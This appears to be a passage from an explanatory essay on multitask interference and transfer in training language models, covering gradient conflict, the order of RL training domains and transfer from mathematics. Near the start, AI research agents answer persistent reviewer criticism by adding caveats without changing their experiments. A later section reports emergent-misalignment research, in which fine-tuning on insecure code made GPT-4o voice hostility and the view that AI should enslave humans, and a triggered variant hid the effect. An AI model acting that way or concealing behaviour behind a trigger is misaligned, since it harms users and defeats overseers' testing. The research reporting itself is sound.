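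Some individual skills were weak. Both papers were hard to read and exceeded the conference's page limit, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. The most interesting failure, though, was in how the agents connected the steps. They could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer and to outside reviewing tools, much like the critics Drexler wanted among his services. The AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not go back and change the experiments.

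The agent thus received a useful criticism, but the criticism did not affect the decision it concerned. One could describe this as an interaction that the system handled badly or as a lack of one skill, research judgement. The researchers disagree about whether the problem was creativity, judgement or an inability to abandon an early conclusion. The evidence is limited to two papers, graded by people who knew that an AI had written them, although a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. A sharper test would let a human researcher decide only when to drop an approach and start again, and leave everything else to the agent. If the papers became much better, the agent's missing ability would be making that single decision, which depends on all the other steps.

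## Do tasks help or hinder one another when one network learns them all?

The success of general models in contests doesn't show whether learning one skill makes others easier or harder to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues, in arguing for specialists, assume that effort spent on one task does little for the rest, while the compact view predicts that much of it carries over. Tasks that are unrelated in use can also interact during learning because they depend on the same weights, as chess and translation do in the joint system.

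### What a step on one task does to another

Let g1 and g2 be the gradients of the losses on tasks 1 and 2 at the network's current weights θ. A step on task 1 moves the weights to θ − ηg1. If the step is small, the change in loss 2 is approximately

L2(θ − ηg1) − L2(θ) ≈ −η (g1 · g2)

The dot product g1 · g2 multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the products. If it is positive, the gradients are aligned, and a step on task 1 also lowers loss 2. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and the step raises loss 2. If it is zero, the gradients are perpendicular, and loss 2 stays about the same.

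Suppose a network has two weights, with g1 = (2, 0), g2 = (−1, 1) and η = 0.1. Then g1 · g2 = −2, so a step on task 1 alone raises the loss on task 2 by 0.2.

| Direction of the step | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 alone: (2, 0) | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Task 2 alone: (−1, 1) | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Sum of the two: (1, 1) | −0.2 | 0 |
| Gradient surgery: (1, 2) | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Joint training follows the sum of the gradients. In this example it makes half as much progress on task 1 as a specialist would, and none on task 2.

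Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2020, which they called gradient surgery or PCGrad. When two gradients conflict, the method removes from each one the part that points against the other:

g1′ = g1 − (g1 · g2 / |g2|²) g2

Here |g2|² is the dot product of g2 with itself, which is 2, so g1′ = (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1). The same operation turns g2 into (−1, 1) + ½(2, 0) = (0, 1). The network then steps along the sum of the two adjusted gradients, (1, 2), which lowers task 1's loss by 0.2 and task 2's by 0.1. Task 2 now improves, and task 1 improves as much as it did without surgery. Both tasks still improve more slowly than they would in separate networks, so surgery reduces the conflict but doesn't make the tasks help each other.

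According to the formula, a training step on either task harms performance on the other by the same amount, because g1 · g2 = g2 · g1. That harm may be larger relative to one task's own gain. In the table, it cancels everything task 2 gains from its own step, but only half of what task 1 gains. The order of training should also make no difference, since the two steps add up to −η(g1 + g2) in either order. Recent experiments on language models contradict both predictions.

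### From Caruana to Gato

Multitask learning began as a way to improve performance on one main task. In work published in 1997, Rich Caruana trained a network to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk. Some laboratory results arrived only after a patient had entered hospital, so the network couldn't use them as inputs. Caruana made it predict them as extra outputs instead, and its predictions of risk improved. The extra outputs probably pushed the shared part of the network towards features of illness that were useful for all the tasks.

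Later researchers tried to map which tasks help which. For the Taskonomy project (2018), Amir Zamir and colleagues trained networks on 26 visual tasks, such as estimating depth and finding edges, and measured how useful each network's internal features were for the other tasks. Using this map, they could learn ten tasks with about a third of the labelled data that separate training needed. In 2020, Trevor Standley and colleagues studied which visual tasks to train together in one network. Joint training did better than separate networks for some groups of tasks and worse for others. Tasks that helped each other in joint training did not reliably transfer well to each other, and which tasks helped each other changed with the amount of data and the size of the network.

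DeepMind's Gato (2022), a network of about 1.2 billion weights, learned 604 tasks, including video games, image captioning, chat and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It mostly learned by imitating recordings of agents that had each specialised in one task. On more than 450 of the tasks, it reached at least half of the specialist's score, on a scale where random play counts as zero. It matched the average human player in 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari did so in 44. Atari was a small part of Gato's training, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was due to interference between tasks. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, an opinion piece from the time, called Gato's performance "generally inferior to that of single-function models" and doubted that scale alone would lead to general intelligence.

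Larger models have more room for many tasks. In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues found that adding languages to a model of fixed size eventually made it worse at them on average, and that a larger model recovered some of the loss. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues reported in 2023 that different kinds of data, such as speech and text, competed in small models, but that a model with 30 billion weights trained on both did better than models trained on either alone. The explanation may be partly geometric. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n in size, which is 0.1 for a hundred weights but less than 0.00002 for four billion. Gradients are not random directions, but in large networks the gradients of different tasks are often nearly perpendicular.

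Scale also led researchers to look for these interactions in reinforcement learning, because nobody sorts pretraining data by task. Developers choose the domains for reinforcement learning one by one, and can train on them in sequence or in a mixture.

### Which task comes first

The following experiments use the same basic reinforcement learning method, GRPO, which compares several answers to each question and favours those that score above their average.

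Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained Alibaba model with four billion weights. They used 5,000 problems from each of four domains: mathematics, science, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and a mix of other puzzles. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | Mathematics | Science |
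|---|---|---|
| Only the domain tested | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 |

Studying mathematics first slightly improved both scores. Studying it second lowered both, even the mathematics score, although mathematics was then the more recent subject. Other pairs had different effects. Science training lowered the logic score of 88.1 by 5.1 points when it came after logic and by 7.6 points when it came before. Scores on the mixed puzzles rose or fell by less than two points.

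Yang and colleagues don't explain these effects, but in science the model may partly have lost the habit of answering multiple-choice questions properly, rather than knowledge of the subject. The science training had consisted entirely of such questions, and the model's score of 25.4% after mathematics training is about what guessing would achieve with four options.

Psychologists have known about this kind of loss since 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. While learning the second set of sums, it quickly lost the first. Children don't lose the ability to add one when they learn to add two. The effect became known as catastrophic forgetting, and networks are especially prone to it because the same weights store old and new skills.

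Earlier training can also limit what a network learns later. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this rigidity in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and on open-ended chat, in both orders. The model that learned mathematics first scored 9.6 points below a chat specialist on chat. The model that learned chat first scored only 1.3 points below a mathematics specialist on mathematics, although it lost some of its chat ability.

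They connect rigidity with entropy, a measure of how varied a model's choices of the next token are. Mathematics training usually lowered entropy, and chat training usually raised it. In reinforcement learning, a model can only learn from the answers it tries, so a model that answers in a narrow range of ways has less to learn from. Training on the first domain therefore affects the data for the second as well as the weights, and the gradient formula doesn't account for the effect on the data.

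Cai and colleagues suggest training first on domains that keep a model's answers varied. Their results support this for Qwen, which ended with a chat score of 41.0 when trained on chat first and 38.3 when trained on mathematics first. But training on chat first was much worse for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which ended with a chat score of −0.1 (the scale allows negative scores), compared with 31.0 for the opposite order.

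### Learning everything at once

Mixing the domains avoids having to choose an order. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science and logic together, it averaged 71.9 across the three, compared with 70.0 for the best of the six orders of training on one domain at a time and 56.3 for the worst. Its logic score rose to 95.4, from 88.1 with logic training alone, but its mathematics score fell slightly, from 82.8 to 80.4.

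*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares mixing with the main alternative, training a specialist in each domain and then merging the specialists into one model. The experiments started from the same Qwen3-4B-Base, but the model was first fine-tuned on 14 million examples from many domains. Reinforcement learning then covered mathematics, programming, science, following instructions and using software tools. The mixed model averaged 61.2 on nine tests and the best merged model averaged 61.6, while mixing took 58% as many hours of computing as merging.

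The comparison with the separate specialists is better evidence about interference. Each specialist had 400 training steps in its own domain, whereas the mixed model divided 1,000 steps among five domains, or about 200 each, half as many. The mixed model still beat the relevant specialist on six of the nine tests. It lost by about two points on each of the two programming tests and by a negligible amount on one of the science tests.

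But averages can hide a lot of interference. The same study compared the mixed model with the mathematics specialist on each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, using 64 attempts per problem. According to the paper's text, the mixed model did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and the same on 3, but the printed results show 12, 9 and 9. On one problem the success rate rose from 5% to 55%, and on another it fell from 81% to 58%. Differences this large are unlikely to be chance. Four problems account for most of the gains, and on the other 26 the mixed model was on average about two percentage points worse than the specialist. Mathematics as a whole is therefore too broad a category to describe what improved and what got worse.

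The mixed model had also become much worse at checking its own reasoning. When the experimenters showed the models their own reasoning and asked whether it was good enough to support a correct answer, the mixed model averaged 58.1 across four tests. The merged models scored 81.0 and 82.3, and the model had scored 83.3 before any reinforcement learning. The experiment used only one wording of the question, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Checking was not one of the five domains, so someone who tested only those would have concluded that mixing did almost no harm. This is a further difficulty for the measurement claim, since interference can damage an ability that nobody thought to list.

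Other studies find more conflict between their training domains. Cai and colleagues mixed mathematics and chat in several proportions, and even with 90% mathematics the model didn't match a mathematics specialist. The results may differ because the domains in *To Mix or To Merge* all have answers that a program can check, whereas chat training rewards responses that a second model scores highly. The model in *To Mix or To Merge* was also fine-tuned extensively beforehand, which may have given it a common basis for all five domains. Neither study varied these factors separately.

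To reduce the conflict, Cai and colleagues applied gradient surgery separately to each module, such as one layer's attention weights, so that a conflict in one module wouldn't restrict the others. This raised the average score from 40.4 with plain mixing to 44.9 for Qwen, and from 25.9 to 30.2 for Llama. Surgery on the whole gradient reached 44.2 and 30.1, so treating the modules separately added little. Performance fell sharply in both domains when the surgery skipped the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. These layers contain very few weights, which suggests that conflicts can be concentrated in a small part of the network.

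The gains have not been consistent in later tests. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, trained models on a mix of mathematics, programming, instruction following and chat. Modular surgery raised the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 0.430 to 0.456, but lowered that of the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base from 0.351 to 0.327, mainly because the programming score fell by more than half. Tasks also interfered with one another in the larger model, where plain mixed training reduced the programming score from 0.331 to 0.260 even though programming was a quarter of the training data.

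### Where the damage occurs

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 after the mathematics stage to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. Yet during joint training, the cosine similarity between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero over the whole network. Within individual modules, some gradients consistently conflicted and others consistently agreed.

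Local conflict of this kind doesn't necessarily do harm. Suppose each of two modules has one weight, the tasks' gradients are g1 = (2, 2) and g2 = (1, −1), and the learning rate η is 0.1. A step on task 1 lowers loss 2 by 0.2 through the first module and raises it by 0.2 through the second, so the effects cancel. But the optimisers that train large models rescale the gradient for each weight, so the actual step may have a different direction. If the optimiser halves the step in the first module, the direction becomes (1, 2) and loss 2 rises by 0.1. A whole-network similarity of zero is therefore weak evidence that two tasks don't affect each other.

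Reinforcement learning barely changed at least 77% of the weights in each of the four specialists that Ding and colleagues trained for comparison. They then took the 10% of neurons that changed most in each specialist and measured the overlap between each pair of specialists, dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was below 0.19 for every pair, which they call weak. But two random sets of this size would have an overlap of only about 0.05, so training did tend to change the same neurons in different specialists.

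The tasks overlapped more in the neurons they used than in the ones they changed. Among the 10% most active neurons, the overlap was highest between mathematics and question answering, at 0.515, and below 0.3 between creative writing and each of the other domains. This suggests that training on one task can change a few neurons that another task relies on, even if training on that other task barely changed them. The direction of the changes also mattered. Programming and mathematics tended to change their shared neurons in the same direction, and training on programming alone raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 59.6. Mathematics and question answering changed neurons in opposite directions in some early layers and in similar directions in some middle layers.

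To test this account, Ding and colleagues undid part of the question-answering training. They selected neurons that both tasks used, that question-answering training had changed a lot, and that the two tasks pushed in conflicting directions. Returning these neurons, 1.3% of the network, to their earlier state recovered 20% of the lost mathematics score, while doing the same to a random selection of equal size recovered nothing. A broader selection of 9.8%, which included attention weights, recovered 57% and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points. This direct intervention is better evidence than the overlaps alone that the selected parts of the network caused some of the damage.

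Much of the skill also came back quickly. After all four stages, a short return to mathematics training raised the score from 57.7 to 66.0, and the other three scores changed by less than a point. The network had evidently kept some of what it had learned about mathematics, since a much weaker starting model had needed a full course of training to get that far. The results come from single training runs, so small differences mean little.

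### How aligned gradients can do damage

The gradient formula describes an infinitely small step. For a step of any real size, the slope of the loss changes along the way. If δ is the change in the weights, the exact change in loss 2 is

L2(θ + δ) − L2(θ) = g2 · δ + ½ δᵀ H δ

The first term is the earlier formula with δ = −ηg1. In the second term, H contains the second derivatives of loss 2, suitably averaged along the path from θ to θ + δ. The product δᵀ H δ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards in the direction of the step. Ding and colleagues use this decomposition to explain how tasks with nearly perpendicular gradients can harm each other.

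A network with one weight w is enough to show the effect. Suppose the loss on task 2 is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and a step on task 1 increases w by 0.4.

| Starting value of w | First term | Curvature term | Change in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | +0.16 | −0.64 |
| 0.9 | −0.08 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.16 | +0.16 |

In the middle row the gradients are aligned, because increasing w slightly would reduce both losses. The formula predicts that loss 2 will fall by 0.08, but the step overshoots and the loss rises by 0.08. The same step lowers loss 2 when the network has learned little of task 2, but raises it when the network has almost mastered the task.

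Curvature may explain a reversal seen in the experiments. Question-answering training raised the mathematics score of the original Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 43.2 to 55.3, but lowered it from 66.5 to 59.9 when the model had just been trained on mathematics. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with another pair of tasks. Mathematics training raised the science score of an untrained model from about 11% to 20%, but lowered that of a science-trained model from 38% to 25%. The explanation remains uncertain because test scores are not losses and these runs took many steps.

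It can also explain why order matters. After a step on task 1, the gradient for task 2 is no longer exactly g2. If H1 and H2 are the second derivatives of the two losses, then one step on task 1 followed by one on task 2 leads approximately to

θ − η(g1 + g2) + η² H2 g1

while the opposite order leads to

θ − η(g1 + g2) + η² H1 g2

With η = 0.1, the final terms are multiplied by only 0.01. But sequential training takes hundreds of steps in one domain before starting the next, so the differences can build up.

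Lin and colleagues tested whether gradient alignment predicts damage. They gave Qwen3-4B one training step on mathematics and then one on chat, and measured how much the chat step reduced the probability of fixed answers to separate mathematics problems. The two tasks' gradients were aligned at the start in 9 of the 16 repetitions that the paper plots, and some of those 9 still showed substantial damage. Across the 32 repetitions in its appendix, the rank correlation between gradient conflict and damage was −0.19, whereas a useful predictor would have had a clearly positive correlation.

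They did better with a measure of how far the second step reversed the first. For each token in a set of mathematics answers, let u be the change in its log-probability after the mathematics step and d the change after the chat step. If u is negative and d is positive, the token adds −u × d to the measure. For example, a token whose log-probability falls by 0.3 and then rises by 0.2 adds 0.06. The measure's correlation with damage was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69).

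The experiment was very small. Its two steps changed only the last block of the network and its output layer, about 2.5% of the weights, and each step used two questions. The result shows that aligned gradients don't guarantee harmless training, but it doesn't show that reversals explain most interference in a long training run. The measure also requires taking both steps first, so developers can't use it alone to predict whether two tasks will conflict.

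### Can the separate tasks tell us how they will interact?

The reversals are strong evidence that interactions between tasks don't depend only on the tasks themselves. If they did, we could work out which tasks to train together by comparing descriptions of them. With mathematics and question answering, the effect of one on the other changed from help to harm depending on whether the model had already trained on mathematics. The better order for chat and mathematics differed between Qwen and Llama.

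Knowing how each pair of tasks interacts isn't always enough to predict how a larger group will interact, either. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on science before logic lowered the logic score by 7.6 points, and training on mathematics before logic lowered it by 0.3. If these losses simply added up, a model that learned science, then mathematics, then logic would score about 80 on logic, but it scored 63.8. Swapping science and mathematics wouldn't change the sum, yet the model trained in that order scored 75.9. When Standley and colleagues trained networks jointly on visual tasks, results for pairs predicted results for larger groups fairly well.

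Some rough predictions hold up. Mathematics and programming often help each other, probably because both depend on long chains of careful reasoning. Domains that push a model's answers in opposite directions, like mathematics and chat, are more likely to conflict. A short trial run on the actual model can add information, since its result depends on the model as well as the tasks. But it can also mislead, because the tasks may interact differently once the model has learned more.

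A list of task mappings therefore doesn't show how learning one task affects learning the others, which matters a great deal to anyone building a general system. The behaviour claim still holds because it concerns only the result. The evidence both supports and counts against the construction claim. Training the parts separately avoids interference, but it also gives up the help that tasks can give one another. That help let one model trained on a mix of domains beat its specialists on six of nine tests with half as much training in each domain.

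## How far does training on one task improve others?

In the joint-training experiments, researchers mostly tested models on domains included in the training. A stricter test of transfer is to train a model on one task and then test it on tasks that were not in the training.

GPT-2, trained only to predict text, passed an early version of this test in reading comprehension. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, could also pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. With no examples, it solved 77% of two-digit additions. With a few dozen, it solved all of them, about 80% of three-digit additions and only 9% of five-digit ones. The researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

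A few dozen sums are too few to teach addition from scratch, so the examples probably raised GPT-3's score from 77% to 100% by making an ability it already had easier to use.

### What a gain can mean

When training on one task improves a model's performance on another, the model may have learned a new skill that both tasks need. It may instead have become more likely to use an ability it already had from pretraining, or have learned to give its answers in the format the test requires.

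Answer format can have a large effect on scores. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a test, but the scoring program recognises the format of only a third of its answers, so it scores 20%. Training on another subject could raise its score to 60% by teaching it to mark its final answer clearly, even if it solves no more problems than before.

Researchers look for abilities a model already had before training by letting it try each problem many times. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1%, this is 1% with one attempt and more than 99.9% with 1,024. If training raises p from 1% to 50%, the model does much better on a single attempt, but Pass@1024 hardly changes.

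Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found this pattern when they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, the success rate for single attempts rose from 16% to 33%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. The fall is weak evidence that the model lost anything, because it comes from just two problems, one of which the original model had solved three times and the other once. On BoxNet, a puzzle about moving boxes to their targets, the single-attempt rate rose from 4% to 10% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%, which looks more like a new skill. But a model that fails a problem 1,024 times may still have a success rate of up to about 0.3% on it, so this test can't prove that an ability was absent.

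### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mathematical training helps with other tasks by comparing more than 20 existing models. Many had improved at mathematics without improving at much else. The models whose gains carried over well to other tasks had mostly been trained by reinforcement learning, while those whose gains carried over poorly had mostly been trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates written solutions.

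The existing models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, and rewarded the other when its own solutions reached the right final answer. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
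| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Reading comprehension (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

To summarise such results, they define a Transferability Index. It divides the average relative gain in another group of tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

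TI = 100 × (average of (after − before) / before, other tests) / (the same average, mathematics tests)

On four tests that need little reasoning, RL has an index of +29.3 and SFT has −41.2. But relative gains are very sensitive to low starting scores. The RL model's score on CoQA rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a gain of 182%, and without that test the RL index would fall from 29.3 to about 5. The index also becomes very large when the gain in mathematics is small. A third version of the model, which imitated solutions without long reasoning, barely improved at mathematics and got an index of +741.5 on the other reasoning tests. Plain score differences are therefore more informative.

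Some of those differences probably reflect format more than ability. HaluEval questions require a yes or no answer, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% means that the fine-tuned model almost never gave a usable answer. The original Qwen model's CoQA score is also suspicious. Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured it at 11.8, far below the 55 that the much smaller GPT-2 had scored, and the later model is unlikely to be that much worse at reading.

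Format is a less likely explanation for the RL model's 15-point gain on graduate-level science questions. The original model scored 42.6% on that multiple-choice test, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so it was already giving usable answers to many of the questions. In programming, the RL model gained 11 points while the fine-tuned model lost 8. RL on mathematics therefore seems to help in some other subjects, though less broadly than the index suggests.

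One reason may be that reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it wrote itself, whereas SFT pushes it towards someone else's way of writing. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's token probabilities much less than SFT did. But they also found that on tests that need little reasoning, the two methods shifted the model's internal activity by almost the same amount (36.9 for RL and 38.2 for SFT), even though the average score was 53.2 after RL and 21.1 after SFT. The size of the internal shift therefore can't explain the gap in scores.

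Other studies also favour RL. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divided reasoning into five skills, such as calculation and checking for errors. RL kept the five more balanced, while SFT often raised one or two and lowered others. Neither method transferred well from mathematics to tasks that need little reasoning. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models trained on a specialised kind of mathematics, first by imitating examples and then with RL. Their scores on four ordinary mathematics tests rose only during RL.

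### Which domains gain from others?

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models, each on 3,000 examples from one of six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They then tested each copy on all six.

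Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved after training in almost any domain, but performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little without direct training. The researchers suggest that this is because of pretraining. Web text contains much mathematics, code and science, so a model may already have abilities in those fields that almost any RL will bring out. It contains fewer logic grids, so the model has to learn to solve them during RL.

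They tried to rule out format as the explanation by continuing each training run until the scores stopped rising, so that the model had finished learning how to respond. The larger model, which already followed instructions better, showed the same pattern. Other experiments provide further evidence that the models already had the abilities. Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random, although other model families responded much less. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that RL on chat prompts, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as RL on mathematics did. If that result holds, most of the gain can't depend on learning new mathematics.

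By contrast, almost all the difference in scores on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who owns which pet, came from practice on the puzzles themselves. A model with seven billion weights scored 39.4 after training in all six domains, including zebra puzzles. Three other models built from the same base but trained mainly on mathematics and science scored 1.0 or less.

Transfer also depends on the difficulty of the tasks. Training in other domains helped more with school-level mathematics and simple programming than with competition problems. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues removed the easier mathematics problems from the training data, the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its score on HumanEval, a test of simple programming, fell from 82.3 to 73.1.

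Transfer also depends on the training domain. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares four domains and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each pair of training and test domains. Training improved on the original model in nine of the twelve pairs where the two domains differed. Training on mathematics helped all three other domains, but training on database queries made mathematics worse. A task similarity score that is the same in both directions could not predict this difference.

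*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most surprising gains. The team wrote programs that generate unlimited puzzles of more than 100 kinds, then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8 to 52.9 and its geometry score from 0.8 to 23.2. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points, although the model made little progress at the games themselves. It therefore probably learned something more general than skill at games, such as working through a problem in steps or clearly indicating its final answer. The scoring program gave a small extra reward for correct formatting, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the rapid early progress to this.

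Scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles fell by about two points after training on either algebra or games. Gains also varied between models. The same mathematical training raised the Qwen model's score on a standard mathematics test by 9.7 points and the score of a Llama model of similar size by 1.1 points.

### The same training in two models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, taken from the study by Huan and colleagues, for the same number of steps. On eight of fourteen tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse, although a few of the changes were smaller than one point.

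| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model had only been pretrained, whereas Google had already taught the Gemma model to follow instructions. Qwen could therefore gain from learning to answer questions properly, which Gemma already did. Gemma also learned much less mathematics from the training, so it had less to transfer.

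The measured gain also depends on how researchers give the test. The two studies started from the same Qwen model, but its planning score before training was 10.7 in one and 54.3 in the other. RL then appeared to add 55 points in the first study and 12 in the second. Since the model was the same, most of the larger gain must depend on how the researchers asked the questions or scored the answers.

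Format can also make a model look worse than it is. In one ToolUse question, the model had to request five facts about axolotls from a database. Before training, it made the correct request and stopped. After training, it made the same request but then wrote a made-up reply and repeated itself, so the scoring program marked it wrong. Some losses were real errors, however. For example, the trained model accepted a claim that one magazine was older than another, although the dates it was given showed otherwise.

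Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose a mechanism that could produce both gains and losses. In their mathematical model, answering a problem has two stages: choosing a method and carrying it out. RL makes the methods that worked in training more likely and the rest less likely, and this preference extends to other tasks with similar features. Let π₀(z) be the probability that the model would originally have chosen method z on a new task, and let S be the set of methods that the training favours most there. After long training, the probability of a method in S is

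π(z) = π₀(z) / Σ_{s ∈ S} π₀(s)

and the probability of every other method is zero. For example, suppose two models choose among four methods for a new task, and each method either always works or never does.

| Method | Works on the new task | Favoured by training | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | 10% → 25% | 30% → 50% |
| B | yes | yes | 30% → 75% | 30% → 50% |
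| C | yes | no | 10% → 0% | 40% → 0% |
| D | no | no | 50% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Success rate | | | 40% → 75% | 70% → 50% |

Training changes both models by the same rule, and neither learns anything new. The first improves because it loses a bad habit (D), while the second gets worse because it loses a good method (C). This could explain why a rough base model improves with training that makes a more polished one worse, and why the same set of mathematical data doesn't always have the same effect on other tasks.

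To test whether RL changes the choice of method, the researchers sampled 16 of the Qwen model's answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. A language model sorted the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. But 12.7% of the later answers used a method that did not appear among the earlier 16. These methods may not be new to the model, since a method it chooses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 samples in 44% of cases. The theory assumes that the features the model uses to compare problems stay fixed, so it can't show whether RL changes those features.

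### When narrow training changes a model's character

Fine-tuning can also spread traits other than skills from one task to others. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were clearly harmful or hostile to people, and some said that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

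Control experiments show that fine-tuning on code does not by itself explain the effect. A model trained on secure code gave almost no hostile answers, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it to teach a class on security. The replies in the two insecure-code data sets were identical, so the model apparently generalised from what the code implied about its writer, not from the code alone. Another model was trained to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. It then gave hostile answers mainly when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would probably have missed the problem.

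Later work produced the same effect with bad medical, financial and sports advice, at rates of up to 40%. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict how well aligned a model's answer to a question would be after the narrow fine-tuning by looking at its internal activity on that question beforehand. As with mathematics, the effect of the training depended on what the model was like before it. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions.

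These results count against the idea that people can specify a general system's mappings one by one, though they don't suggest that training a model to write insecure code makes it more capable at other tasks. In a joint system, changing how the model answers one kind of request can change its answers to others that nobody thought to check, whereas bad training data for the travel model in the switched system would leave the translation model unchanged.

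### Many environments, or one good learner?

Developers now train models in a growing number of RL environments, simulated settings like a web browser or a spreadsheet where a model acts and a program scores the result. If transfer between tasks were strong, a model would seem to need only a few of these environments.

Companies pay experts to build environments for particular programs and kinds of office work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they will not, AGI is not close. He adds that people do not have to rehearse every program they might ever use. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that a human worker does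 not need a separate training programme for each such task, and that the tasks differ between laboratories and from day to day.

Patel considers two replies. The first is that narrow training will produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn better. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. He also notes that an AI researcher doesn't need to practise making slides. The second reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but objects that much of most jobs is specific to one company.

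The second reply is stronger than he acknowledges. A large one-off cost is worth paying if enough customers share it, as with a shared base model, however fast the model learns. So the existence of such environments is weak evidence about generalisation. It would be stronger evidence if developers also had to build them for rare tasks that a new employee learns in an afternoon.

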